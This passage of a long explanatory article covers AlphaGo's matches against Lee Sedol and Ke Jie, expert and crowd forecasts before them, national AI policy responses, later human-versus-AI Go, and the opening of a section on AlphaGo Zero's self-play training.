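Lee resigned when he was only a few points behind. Small margins are weak evidence that an AlphaGo game was close, because the program maximises its chance of winning regardless of the size of the win. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* gives the example of a program that chooses a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty.

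In the third game, Lee started a fight early, but AlphaGo came out of it with more territory. Lee won the fourth game after 180 moves. The fifth was close until near the end, but AlphaGo won when Lee resigned after 280 moves. Lee maintained that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). The 4–1 score doesn't disprove this, because if two players are exactly equal, a given player will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time.

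### What "one in ten thousand" means

After the match, Google announced that, based on its data, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, attributed this figure, which was not a count from human games, to AlphaGo's own calculations. The obvious source is the policy network trained on human games, which outputs a probability for each move. The figure means that a network imitating KGS players gave the move a probability of 0.0001. About 325 points were empty, so someone choosing at random would have played there roughly 30 times as often.

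The one-in-10,000 estimate is less precise than it sounds. The network had learned from the games of strong players on an online server, many of them amateurs, rather than from professionals with two hours each to play. Silver and colleagues had tested how often its first choice matched the human move, but that doesn't show that people play moves it rates at 0.0001 once in 10,000 times.

AlphaGo played move 37 because its search can override the prior, as it did for move C in the example above. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasoned that the move's average result must have been very high to make up for such a low prior, and credited the value network because the rollout policy had also learned from human games. The inference about the average result is sound, but the one about the value network does not follow. Rollouts start after the move is played, so a policy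 that would never choose move 37 can still win from the resulting position.

### Move 78

In the fourth game AlphaGo, again Black, had a large area of influence in the upper part of the board and a lead of roughly ten points, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*. Lee's 78th move was a wedge, a white stone placed between two black ones, which threatened several weak points in Black's position at once. In its post-match brief, Google called AlphaGo's reply at move 79 a mistake. AlphaGo made more errors and resigned.

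The correct reply would have kept Black ahead. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond had concluded this by the next day, and according to Go Magic, analysis with later, stronger programs supports his conclusion.

Google gave move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37, and the selection rule explains why such a low probability made the move dangerous. The rule visits moves with the same average result roughly in proportion to their priors. A move with a prior of 0.0001 gets about one visit for every 3,000 that go to a move with a prior of 0.3, and the program starts comparing replies to it only after 40 visits. AlphaGo adjusts the network's probabilities before using them as priors, so the real ratio was probably different. Even so, its favourable estimate before Lee's move probably came from lines that rarely included it.

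This does not explain AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, because by then the wedge was on the board and the search could spend all its time on it. Aja Huang, one of the paper's two lead authors, discussed the failure in a talk in June 2016. Wikipedia's account of the talk links the failure to the policy network's guidance after move 78. If that network also gave the correct reply a low prior, the search would have explored it too little as well. Huang said the team had since fixed the weakness, and that the program now answered move 78 correctly and kept its lead.

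### Was move 37 creative?

Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw move 37. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded, in a statement that Google DeepMind still displays. Scientific American's article, by contrast, found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in AlphaGo's algorithms, only established methods, excellent engineering and fairly standard hardware.

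*AlphaGo is born* (2016), a post on a Princeton blog the day the AlphaGo paper came out, presented the program as a familiar tree search with two learned components. That description is largely right about the parts, since earlier programs had combined tree search with learned move prediction, and TD-Gammon had learned to evaluate positions by self-play. But no one before had trained an evaluation of Go positions good enough to help a strong program, and the ablations show that the combination was far stronger than any part of it.

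A familiar method can still find a new move, and Bailey would have been more surprised if millions of games of self-play had turned up only moves that people already knew. If a creative move is one that is both new to experts and good, the evidence that move 37 was creative is fairly strong. Redmond said that it took him by surprise, and AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later and much stronger program, would make one exchange of moves first and then play the same shoulder hit. Move 78 fits this definition less well because it works only if Black answers wrongly, although it was just as improbable and commentators admired it just as much.

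In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. KataGo's agreement doesn't establish that the move was decisive. That would require comparing it with the best ordinary move, which might also have won.

Hassabis is more cautious about creativity than Lee was. He sees a "creative spark" in the move but writes that "true original invention will require something more", such as inventing a game as deep as Go. AlphaGo had fixed rules and a fixed goal, and it found an unexpected way to reach that goal. Lee's word fits that achievement, but move 37 is not evidence that the program could have chosen a worthwhile problem for itself.

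### Master and Ke Jie

Around New Year 2017, an unknown account on Asian Go servers challenged many of the world's best players to fast games and won all 60. It was a new version of AlphaGo, later known as Master. These wins were much stronger evidence of AlphaGo's superiority to top players than the match in Seoul. If its opponents had had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have had about a 95% chance of winning at least one. But fast games favour a computer, and the new version had yet to play a slower match.

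That match took place in May 2017 in Wuzhen, China, against Ke Jie, who was 19 and ranked first in the world. In the opening game he placed an early stone on the 3–3 point, deep in the corner, a move Google DeepMind (2017) described as rare among human players but common in AlphaGo's play. Ke lost that game on 23 May and the second on 25 May, which decided the best-of-three match, as Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reported. AlphaGo also won the third game, on 27 May. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that DeepMind would publish a paper on Master's design and build a tool to show players AlphaGo's analysis of positions. Ke agreed to be the first to work with DeepMind on the tool, by studying his three losses.

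## What forecasters expected of computer Go before the match

According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, many people had predicted that computers would need at least ten more years to beat a champion. David Fotland, an Amazon engineer who had written a Go program, told the magazine that AlphaGo's leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". After the fifth game in Seoul, Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described the win over Lee as a milestone that AI had reached a decade early. Silver and colleagues had made a similar claim in January about the easier feat of beating a professional on the full-sized board.

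Brundage wrote in an essay on AlphaGo before the match with Lee that he knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on computer Go, and he thought claims that experts had expected a long wait rested on cherry-picked remarks. The evidence of what forecasters expected consists of a few individual predictions, the records of two forecasting websites, and comments from the weeks before the match.

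### Four predictions from before AlphaGo

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in program strength. In 2014 Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, gave an estimate to the magazine *Wired*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one in his book *Superintelligence*. In 2015 Brundage asked for an estimate from Michael Bowling, who had developed the program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker.

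| Year | Who | Prediction | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Yamashita | Programs overtake the best humans in four years | 2015 |
| 2014 | Coulom | About ten years | 2024 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About a decade, if programs keep gaining one dan a year | 2024 |
| 2015 | Bowling | Superhuman program in five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, so Coulom's and Bostrom's estimates were about eight years too late and Yamashita's was about a year too early. Bowling gave only an upper limit, which was correct but doesn't show when he thought the win was most likely. His answer is weaker evidence than a prediction in print, because Brundage reported the conversation after the Fan Hui result had made short estimates look good.

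Programs were improving quickly when Yamashita made his forecast. The program Zen rose from 1 dan on KGS in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post about Zen's 3–1 win over a 1 dan amateur. The blogger, also a 1 dan, found the win shocking.

To turn such a trend into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much stronger the best professionals are than the programs. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a 9 dan professional as equal to a 9 dan amateur. On that scale, Zen was five ranks below the top professionals in 2011. At its recent pace of 1.5 ranks a year, it would have needed a little over three years to catch up, close to Yamashita's four. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a forum thread from about the same time, a Go player guessed from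 this progress that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" off, which he considered soon.

In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) described dramatic improvement in computer Go from around 2005 and slower progress in the few years before they wrote. Their program Fuego had beaten a top professional on the small board in 2009, and they expected programs to match the best humans on the full board "eventually", without giving a date. Crazy Stone was ranked 6 dan in March 2014, one rank higher than Zen in 2012. At that rate of half a rank a year, programs would have reached 9 dan in 2020.

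Bostrom's figures are harder to reconcile with one another. A 6 dan program that gains one dan a year reaches 9 dan in three years. His estimate of a decade makes sense only if the best players were much more than three ranks ahead, and they may have been. DeepMind's tournament rated Crazy Stone at 1,929, and Brundage put Lee at about 3,500. The gap of roughly 1,570 points equals seven amateur ranks at DeepMind's 230 points per rank, or ten at the 158 points that the tournament results suggest. A forecaster who accepted Bostrom's trend could therefore have defended any estimate from three to ten years.

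Yamashita came closest, but partly by luck. Program strength had fallen below his trend line by 2014, and then DeepMind's project pushed it well above. Brundage still saw the episode as evidence for extrapolation over expert intuition. When he reviewed his own 2017 forecasts, he found that he had done better where he could extrapolate numbers than where he had relied on a few optimistic experts.

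### Forecasts between the Fan Hui announcement and the match

In late December 2015, users of the forecasting site Metaculus began answering *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), a question about Go that attracted 131 forecasters. Their median forecast was about 30% until 27 January 2016, when Google DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, and then it rose to about 90%. The crowd scored −4.4, below the zero that Metaculus gives someone who answers 50% throughout, so its late confidence didn't quite make up for its early doubt.

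This is the best record of people changing their minds about computer Go, but the 30% forecast implied a fairly short wait, since an event with a 30% chance each year is more likely than not to happen within two years. The question also covered beating any ranked professional, which is much easier than beating Lee. Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened, and without that hint the crowd might have started lower.

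After the announcement, experts still disagreed about whether AlphaGo could beat Lee. *Nature* collected opinions that day, and Scientific American reprinted them in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of Fuego's developers, would have bet on the human. He pointed out that IBM's chess program began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov, though he thought a Go program could reach the top within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. She said Lee Sedol doubted the program was as strong as he was, which fits his own forecast that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

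Amateur players agreed with him. In late January, Uberdude (2016) opened a poll on a Go forum titled *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* Of 113 votes, 80 went to Lee, 23 to AlphaGo and 10 to "too close to call". Only 12 people picked the actual result, a 4–1 win for AlphaGo.

These doubts were reasonable if AlphaGo stayed as it was in October. Its rating of 3,140 was 360 points below Lee's, so it had about an 11% chance of winning each game and about a 1% chance of winning three or more out of five. Anyone who expected AlphaGo to win had to believe that DeepMind would close most or all of that gap in five months. Some players on the forum mentioned this possibility, but they had no way to measure the program's progress.

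Forecasters on the web were more optimistic. Good Judgment Open, a site that grew out of forecasting tournaments, opened the question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) on 2 February, and it drew 571 forecasters. On 8 March, the day before the first game, they gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match, and Metaculus users gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February. The final forecast of 98% shown on Good Judgment Open dates from after AlphaGo had won the first two games.

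By then the Metaculus crowd had become too confident in AlphaGo. On the question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 forecasters gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one, or about 9% per game. He won the second of the three.

### Did superforecasters give AlphaGo 20%?

These percentages became evidence in a 2021 argument about whether AI progress comes in jumps, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano also used Elo ratings to calculate how far ahead of trend AlphaGo was. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, the people with the best records in Good Judgment's tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. He said he had bet with them and changed his mind afterwards.

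Another participant looked up the 64% and 65%, called Yudkowsky's statement false, and added that much of his argument depended on AlphaGo having been a surprise. Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to everyone and that he had meant superforecasters in particular. He linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open as an example, but said he might be misremembering having read it at the time.

The comment thread partly supports him. A forecaster there, whom another user called a superforecaster, gave AlphaGo a 10% chance, then lowered it to 5%, as Good Judgment Open still shows. He would have started from about 1%, close to the figure calculated above for the October program, and he raised it only a little for improvement since then. He thought Lee had a 65–75% chance of winning all five games. Like Schaeffer, he reasoned from chess, where computers took nine years to go from beating an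 International Master to beating Kasparov.

In a separate thread on Good Judgment Open, a second superforecaster gave 8%. He agreed that odds of 3 to 2 on Lee would be an easy bet at that probability, but he wouldn't place it. He said that part of his 8% was "playing the game" of the site's scoring system.

Two people are too few to establish what superforecasters as a group believed, and no one in the argument has cited a published average for them. The user who questioned both forecasters mentioned others who gave AlphaGo 60% or more, but didn't say whether any of them were superforecasters. On Metaculus, a fairly large share of users chose 20%, but more than 80% chose something higher. So Yudkowsky was right that some superforecasters were badly wrong, but if he meant forecasters in general, he was mistaken.

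The same user also raised the best argument against the low estimates. DeepMind had chosen to play in March and had put up a million-dollar prize, which would be odd for a company that expected to lose 95% of the time. Unlike outsiders, DeepMind could test its current program against the October version, so its confidence was informative. The forecaster who had estimated 5% replied that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions.

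A participant in the 2021 discussion defended Yudkowsky's broader point, saying that the surprise had come earlier, when the other Metaculus forecast rose to 90%. That rise supports Yudkowsky's point better than his own recollection does, subject to the reservations above about what forecasters were asked.

### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but that people should be slightly less surprised by it, partly because the chart in DeepMind's paper left out the latest rivals. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range on KGS, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. The best version of darkforest, built by one or two Facebook researchers, had reached a solid 5 dan, a gain of two or three ranks in a few months. Programs that used deep learning were already improving quickly, and AlphaGo's lead over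 the best of them was smaller than the chart suggested.

The comparison with Crazy Stone also involved unequal hardware. The largest AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while Brundage could find no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs, apart from darkforest, which used GPUs. The long-run chart on computer-go.info has the same problem, since the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was rated around 2,200, which Brundage described as only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen.

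That is too dismissive, because a rating of 2,200 is about 270 points above Crazy Stone, enough to win 83% of games. Hardware also cannot explain AlphaGo's lead over Facebook's darkforest. The largest version of darkforest had 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, although it had only 8 CPUs. Brundage thought the best comparison would be with darkforest on equivalent hardware, but nobody had run that test.

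Brundage also adjusted for training data and team size. Until DeepMind trained a program by self-play alone, no one could tell how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on human games, and Brundage admitted that he hadn't checked what data other programs had used. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, including Go programming experts such as David Silver and Aja Huang, which made the project closer in scale to Deep Blue than to anything else in computer Go. Brundage argued that AI has several states of the art at any time, depending on the resources available, and that AlphaGo on its cluster and Crazy Stone represent two different ones.

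Brundage then made a forecast from the relationship between GPUs and Elo in DeepMind's scaling tests. Those tests allowed two seconds per move, so he extended the relationship to the equivalent of five minutes per move, closer to the conditions of the Lee match. This gave an Elo rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

The calculation can be checked roughly. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, about four and a half doublings, added 250 points, or 56 per doubling. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, a little over seven doublings. At 56 points each, these would add about 400 points to the distributed version's 3,140, for a total of about 3,540. If each doubling instead added 40 points, as going from four GPUs to eight did, the total would be about 3,430.

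The projection's weak point is its assumption that extra computing power keeps improving play at the same rate, which Brundage admitted might not hold. A user on *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* objected that AlphaGo was only slightly stronger with 280 GPUs than with 112. The match couldn't test the projection, because DeepMind had also improved the program by March. But before the first game, Brundage had given reasons to think AlphaGo might be about as strong as Lee even without better networks, and he concluded that it had "a very good chance" of winning.

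### Timing, resources and method

The evidence that AlphaGo surprised people is clearer for how soon it won than for the resources behind it or the way it worked. Coulom and Bostrom had both published estimates of about ten years. Fan Hui had expected to beat the program. Toby Manning, the British Go Association's treasurer, who refereed that match, also expected Fan Hui to win and recalled a general feeling among players that computers needed another ten years or so. All four were well informed, but of them only Coulom and Bostrom had put a date on record, and Yamashita and Bowling had given much shorter estimates. After 27 January, most users of the forecasting sites expected AlphaGo to beat Lee, so the timing was no longer a general surprise.

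The decade estimates also describe what would happen if small teams kept improving programs at the usual rate. According to Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, a gathering of experts in that field generally agreed by early 2015 that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in computer Go. No one seems to have published a forecast of when a company would make that effort or what it would achieve. The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early therefore reflects both how hard Go was and how much Google was willing to spend.

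Brundage noted that more hardware alone had moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, so human skill seems to span a fairly narrow band of what is possible. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms and the computers of that time, its program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. With computers from ten or twenty years earlier, the same algorithms would probably have fallen short.

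AlphaGo's method was not a complete surprise, since programmers had been trying convolutional networks in Go since late 2014, and by February 2016 computer-go.info described them as very effective. The main doubt was about self-play. Myungwan Kim, a professional who reviewed the Fan Hui games, argued that AlphaGo would stop improving if it kept playing mostly against itself, and the superforecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance found his argument convincing.

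Brundage overstated what the networks could do alone when he wrote that AlphaGo beat every existing program even without tree search. In DeepMind's ablation tests, the policy network without search was rated well below the Go program Crazy Stone.

*Go-bot, Go*, published less than two years before the match, gives the clearest sign that part of AlphaGo's method was unexpected. Schaeffer and colleagues expected progress to come from random simulations with "a dash of knowledge". They wrote that learning through self-play had not proved effective in competitions where programs receive only the rules of an unfamiliar game. For Go, they had decided that the best way to handle evaluating positions was to skip it. AlphaGo's value network evaluated positions directly, having learned to do so from self-play.

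## How Go players, the public and governments responded to AlphaGo

Estimates of how many people watched the Seoul match differ. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo page gives more than 200 million worldwide. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million had watched in China alone. Segye Ilbo's *Lee Sedol and Demis Hassabis reunite ten years after the AlphaGo match* (2026) gives "hundreds of millions" without a source. The first two figures cannot both be right unless they count different things, such as people and viewings of separate games.

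Even the lowest audience figure is enormous for a board game, but it doesn't show that anyone acted differently afterwards. South Korea is the best place to look for such a change, because its president publicly cited AlphaGo as a reason for spending money.

### South Korea

On 17 March 2016, two days after the fifth game, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest 1 trillion won, about $860 million, in AI by 2020. She said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late", according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, which relays a report in *Nature*. The plan included a research centre that government and industry would fund jointly. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) lists Samsung, LG Electronics, Naver and Hyundai Motor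 among the companies taking part. Park also wanted a new council to overhaul research and development policy.

The government could hardly have designed a trillion-won programme in two days, and Gizmodo notes that the research centre was reportedly already being planned and that AlphaGo sped it up considerably. The match clearly affected the timing of the announcement, and Park's remark suggests that it also made the spending easier to justify. It is harder to say how much it increased the budget.

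AlphaGo also had little influence on the form of the programme. McFaul and colleagues write that since its first five-year plan in 1962, South Korea has developed by directing money into chosen industries and technologies, often through large family-led conglomerates such as Samsung. After the match, the government applied its usual approach to AI.

One critic, a machine-learning professor who asked *Nature* for anonymity, regretted that most of the money was going to industry rather than universities. The professor said companies would probably get some useful products out of it but were not interested in the research itself.

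The public mood during the match had been dark. "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol," the Go correspondent of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo told New Scientist. By 2017, when the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeated the remark, the mood had turned to enthusiasm for AI. LG Electronics had opened an AI laboratory, the messaging company Kakao was working with Hyundai, and SK Telecom was helping Seoul National University train students in AI.

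Two professors quoted in the article were unimpressed. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase after the match, but that South Korea had neglected the field before then and had trained too few engineers. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at KAIST, a leading technical university, saw a gap between the real technology and newspaper coverage of it. He thought little had changed in practice, though the government, businesses and the media had at least begun to see that AI mattered. Both spoke about a year and a half into a programme meant to run until 2020, which is early to judge research spending. The company projects are also weak evidence of AlphaGo's influence, since technology firms in many countries were opening AI laboratories at the time.

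By 2023, South Korea's record in AI was mixed. McFaul and colleagues found that the country ranked third in the world for AI patents filed between 2010 and 2021, but only 11th for research papers, behind Italy and Japan. Investors put $2.76 billion into privately held Korean AI companies in 2021, more than three times the total Park had announced for the years up to 2020.

None of these figures can be credited to the 2016 programme, because the patent and paper counts start six years before the match and private investment had been rising almost every year since 2014. The lasting change was in policy, where later governments kept AI near the top of their plans. Under a 2019 national strategy, the government aimed to raise the country from tenth to third place in a ranking of digital competitiveness by 2030. In 2020 it redirected money to AI research and promised to build a "data dam", a store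 of public data for companies to train their systems on. It also paid for AI graduate programmes at ten universities, which partly addressed the anonymous professor's complaint.

### China

Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. Lee pointed out that the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan less than two months after Ke Jie lost his last game to AlphaGo in May 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

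The Ke Jie match is unlikely to have shocked the whole country, because most people in China could not watch it live. Shortly before the first game, the authorities ordered Chinese media and websites not to stream it. The Seoul match had no such restriction, and Kai-Fu Lee dated the start of China's enthusiasm for AI to 2016, so the ban doesn't refute his argument that AlphaGo set it off. But that argument has to rest on the Seoul match, not on the two months between the Ke Jie match and the government's AI plan.

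A plan that commits many ministries for thirteen years takes longer than two months to write, and the dates of earlier policies weaken the argument further. In July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, China's State Council named AI as one of the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy, which aimed to spread digital technology through the economy. Four government agencies followed with a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the Seoul match, so AlphaGo could have influenced that plan but not the 2015 policy. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, placed the 2017 plan in a longer series of state plans for science and technology in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018).

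The best evidence that AlphaGo influenced Chinese policy is a July 2017 New York Times report, in which two professors who had advised the government on AI said the match against Lee Sedol had deeply affected Chinese politicians. There were only two of them and they were anonymous, but they were in a position to know. Their account is consistent with the earlier documents if AlphaGo raised the priority of a policy China already had. The term "Sputnik moment" suggests instead that China had not been paying attention to AI before the match.

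### How professionals play now

The effect on Go itself is easier to measure, because nearly every important professional move has been recorded for decades. For *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (*PNAS*, 2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program would have chosen. A small gap meant a good decision. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

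Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, ones not seen before in the same situation, and novelty became more closely associated with quality.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group of professionals without access to the programs, so it cannot exclude other causes. The timing and the size of the dataset still make it much better evidence than players' impressions. It does not show how the players improved. A professional who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well on those moves without judging unfamiliar positions any better. Programs may also have found some of the novel moves before humans played them.

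Lee Sedol's account suggests that imitation is a large part of how professionals now study Go. In a talk at Seoul National University in March 2026, which Kim Im-hun (2026) reported in *Lee Sedol: AI's Go is at the level of a god*, he said that professionals used to research Go programs, but now accept that the programs are stronger and have little choice but to study them as examples to follow. He called the play of programs since 2020 close to that of a god, and said he could no longer bring himself to question their moves.

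Lee had been more positive two years earlier in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), a guest article on Google's website. He wrote that students can learn far more from games played by AI, and that Go had become even more popular in Korea after the match. He gave no figures for Go's popularity, and an article written for the company that built AlphaGo is unlikely to include complaints.

Lee thinks the gap in strength between players has widened, even though anyone can download the AI programs, because the best players make better use of them. He said this in a lecture that Seoul Shinmun reported in *Top players use AI well, and the skill gap has widened* (2026). The claim could be tested with game records, but Lee offered it as an observation. He also described the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top-ranked player, as "heaven and earth", according to Jang Min-kwon (2026)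 in *Since AlphaGo, more use of AI brings out new 'human moves'*. Part of that difference must come from Lee's seven years away from professional play.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

When Lee stopped playing professionally in November 2019, at 36, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

His explanation in an interview with Yeon Ji-an (2026), *I lost my job to AI too, there's no need to panic*, focuses more on the role of a great player than on losing. He had hoped to advance the technique of the game, show others a direction and inspire them. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he could not imagine doing that, and being a professional lost its meaning. He had learned Go as an art, in which there should be no correct answers, but players were now studying with what amounted to an answer sheet.

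With a laugh, Lee described himself as the first person to lose a job to AI. However, no program took his place in tournaments, and Shin Jin-seo and many others kept competing under the same conditions. By his own account, Lee quit because AlphaGo had removed his reason for playing. He has since written books, designed board games, appeared on television and taught at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology.

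Lee told Yeon that he would certainly play AlphaGo again, because it was an honour to be the first, and that he regretted knowing so little about AI and preparing so badly. He thinks much might have been different with more preparation. He may be right about the score in Seoul, where he won a game. But less than ten months later, a newer version of AlphaGo won 60 fast games in a row, so preparation is unlikely to have helped for long.

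Lee now says that he played the wedge at move 78 of the game he won purely in the hope of triggering a bug in AlphaGo, and that he would never have played it against a human. He told the audience at Seoul National University that the move went directly against his beliefs about how Go should be played, and that it was the only time he deliberately made such a move. His account agrees with the later analysis that the wedge works only if Black answers it wrongly, but it fits poorly with the move's reputation as the great example of human inspiration in the match.

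### The tenth anniversary

On 9 March 2026, ten years after the first game, Lee returned to the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where it was played, and created a Go program on stage with the help of an AI agent. Korean coverage presented the event as a move from confrontation to cooperation. Park Eun-hae (2026) reported in *From contest to cooperation* that Lee's partner on stage was the head of Enhans, a company that sells AI agents, so the event was also a product demonstration.

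Google's own celebration followed on 29 April, when Lee and Hassabis met for the first time since the match. Hassabis gave Lee a plaque and called move 37 the "most incredible moment" of 2016, The Korea Times reported in *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). That same week, Hassabis also met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, and signed a memorandum with the science ministry. Google DeepMind (2026) said it would begin by exploring work with Seoul National University, KAIST and three state-backed centres for AI in biology. The government, which had cited AlphaGo in 2016 as a reason to build up Korean AI, was now arranging for Korean scientists to use Google DeepMind's systems.

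Lee's comments on AI in general vary somewhat with where he is speaking. In an article for Google's blog, summarised by Min Na-ri (2026) in *Lee Sedol: AlphaGo was a guide to the future*, he described the effect on employment as progressive change rather than disappearance. Six days earlier, at Seoul National University, he had said that large companies that once hired tens of thousands of people would no longer do so. By August he was telling Yeon that more and more firms had stopped hiring new graduates and other beginners, although he still advised people to find something they wanted to do and build the skills for it.

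He has been more consistent about which tasks people should keep for themselves. He wrote for Google that setting standards, choosing a direction and making the final judgement are human tasks. At the April event he warned that AI could take the lead in people's thinking, which he said would not be collaboration. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Hassabis and Lee Sedol meet again after ten years* (2026), he also said there that he had once been proud of playing creatively, but the match had made him feel like a frog in a well, a Korean expression for someone who mistakes a small world for the whole.

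### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, marked the anniversary in July 2026 with a match between Shin, then 26, and KataGo. The American computer scientist David Wu developed KataGo, an open-source program, from AlphaZero's training methods. The match was not played on even terms. "It is currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game," Shin said beforehand, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reported.

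Shin therefore started each of the three games with two stones on the board, a lead of about 18 points. He also had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean player Shin Jin-seo 9 dan defeats the AI KataGo* (2026). Shin received 50 million won for each game he played and another 50 million for each he won.

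| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo wins by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin wins by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin wins by 11.5 points | 221 |

The broadcast's estimate of Shin's chances started at about 99%, but it assumed a program's skill on both sides. In the first game he made a mistake in the lower-right corner and lost. For the second he chose an opening sequence of more than 50 moves that AI had made popular, and he played it without error. It settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Shin had also planned to avoid fights, but at move 102 he checked that he had enough time left to calculate the consequences and cut a large group of white stones in two, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. In the third game his estimated chances never fell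 below 95%.

Shin did not think his result compared with Lee's single win on even terms, and he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo regularly with a two-stone handicap, The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). His caution was reasonable, because even with only a 30% chance in each game, he would win at least two games out of three about 22% of the time. Before the match he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with the same handicap, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

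Still, these results are hard to reconcile with some analysts' suggestion that a professional might need six handicap stones. Park Jung-sang, a 9 dan professional who commented on the match, credited the result to ten years of training with AI and thought that without it even three stones would have been difficult. He could not test this, but it fits what Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in the game records.

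The handicap may also make the gap between KataGo and Shin look smaller than it would in an even game. According to Shin, KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A strong human giving two stones to a weaker player would set traps and make the position as confusing as possible, because ordinary good moves may not recover the deficit in time.

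## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning without human games

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), published in *Nature* that October, introduced AlphaGo Zero. The program began by playing at random and learned only from its own games, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from human games. KataGo's training method goes back to this paper.

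Before the Seoul match, the team had already retrained AlphaGo's value network several times on fast games that the program played against itself using search. Silver and colleagues describe this as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero's method.

### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network where AlphaGo used two. The network takes a position and returns a probability p for every move and a value v, between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The input is 17 grids. Sixteen show each player's stones on the current turn and the previous seven, and the last gives the colour to play. The team dropped AlphaGo's 48 hand-designed grids and its rollouts.

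To choose a move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations with AlphaGo's selection rule. Whenever a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it with v alone. After the last simulation, each move's share of the visits gives a second set of probabilities, π.

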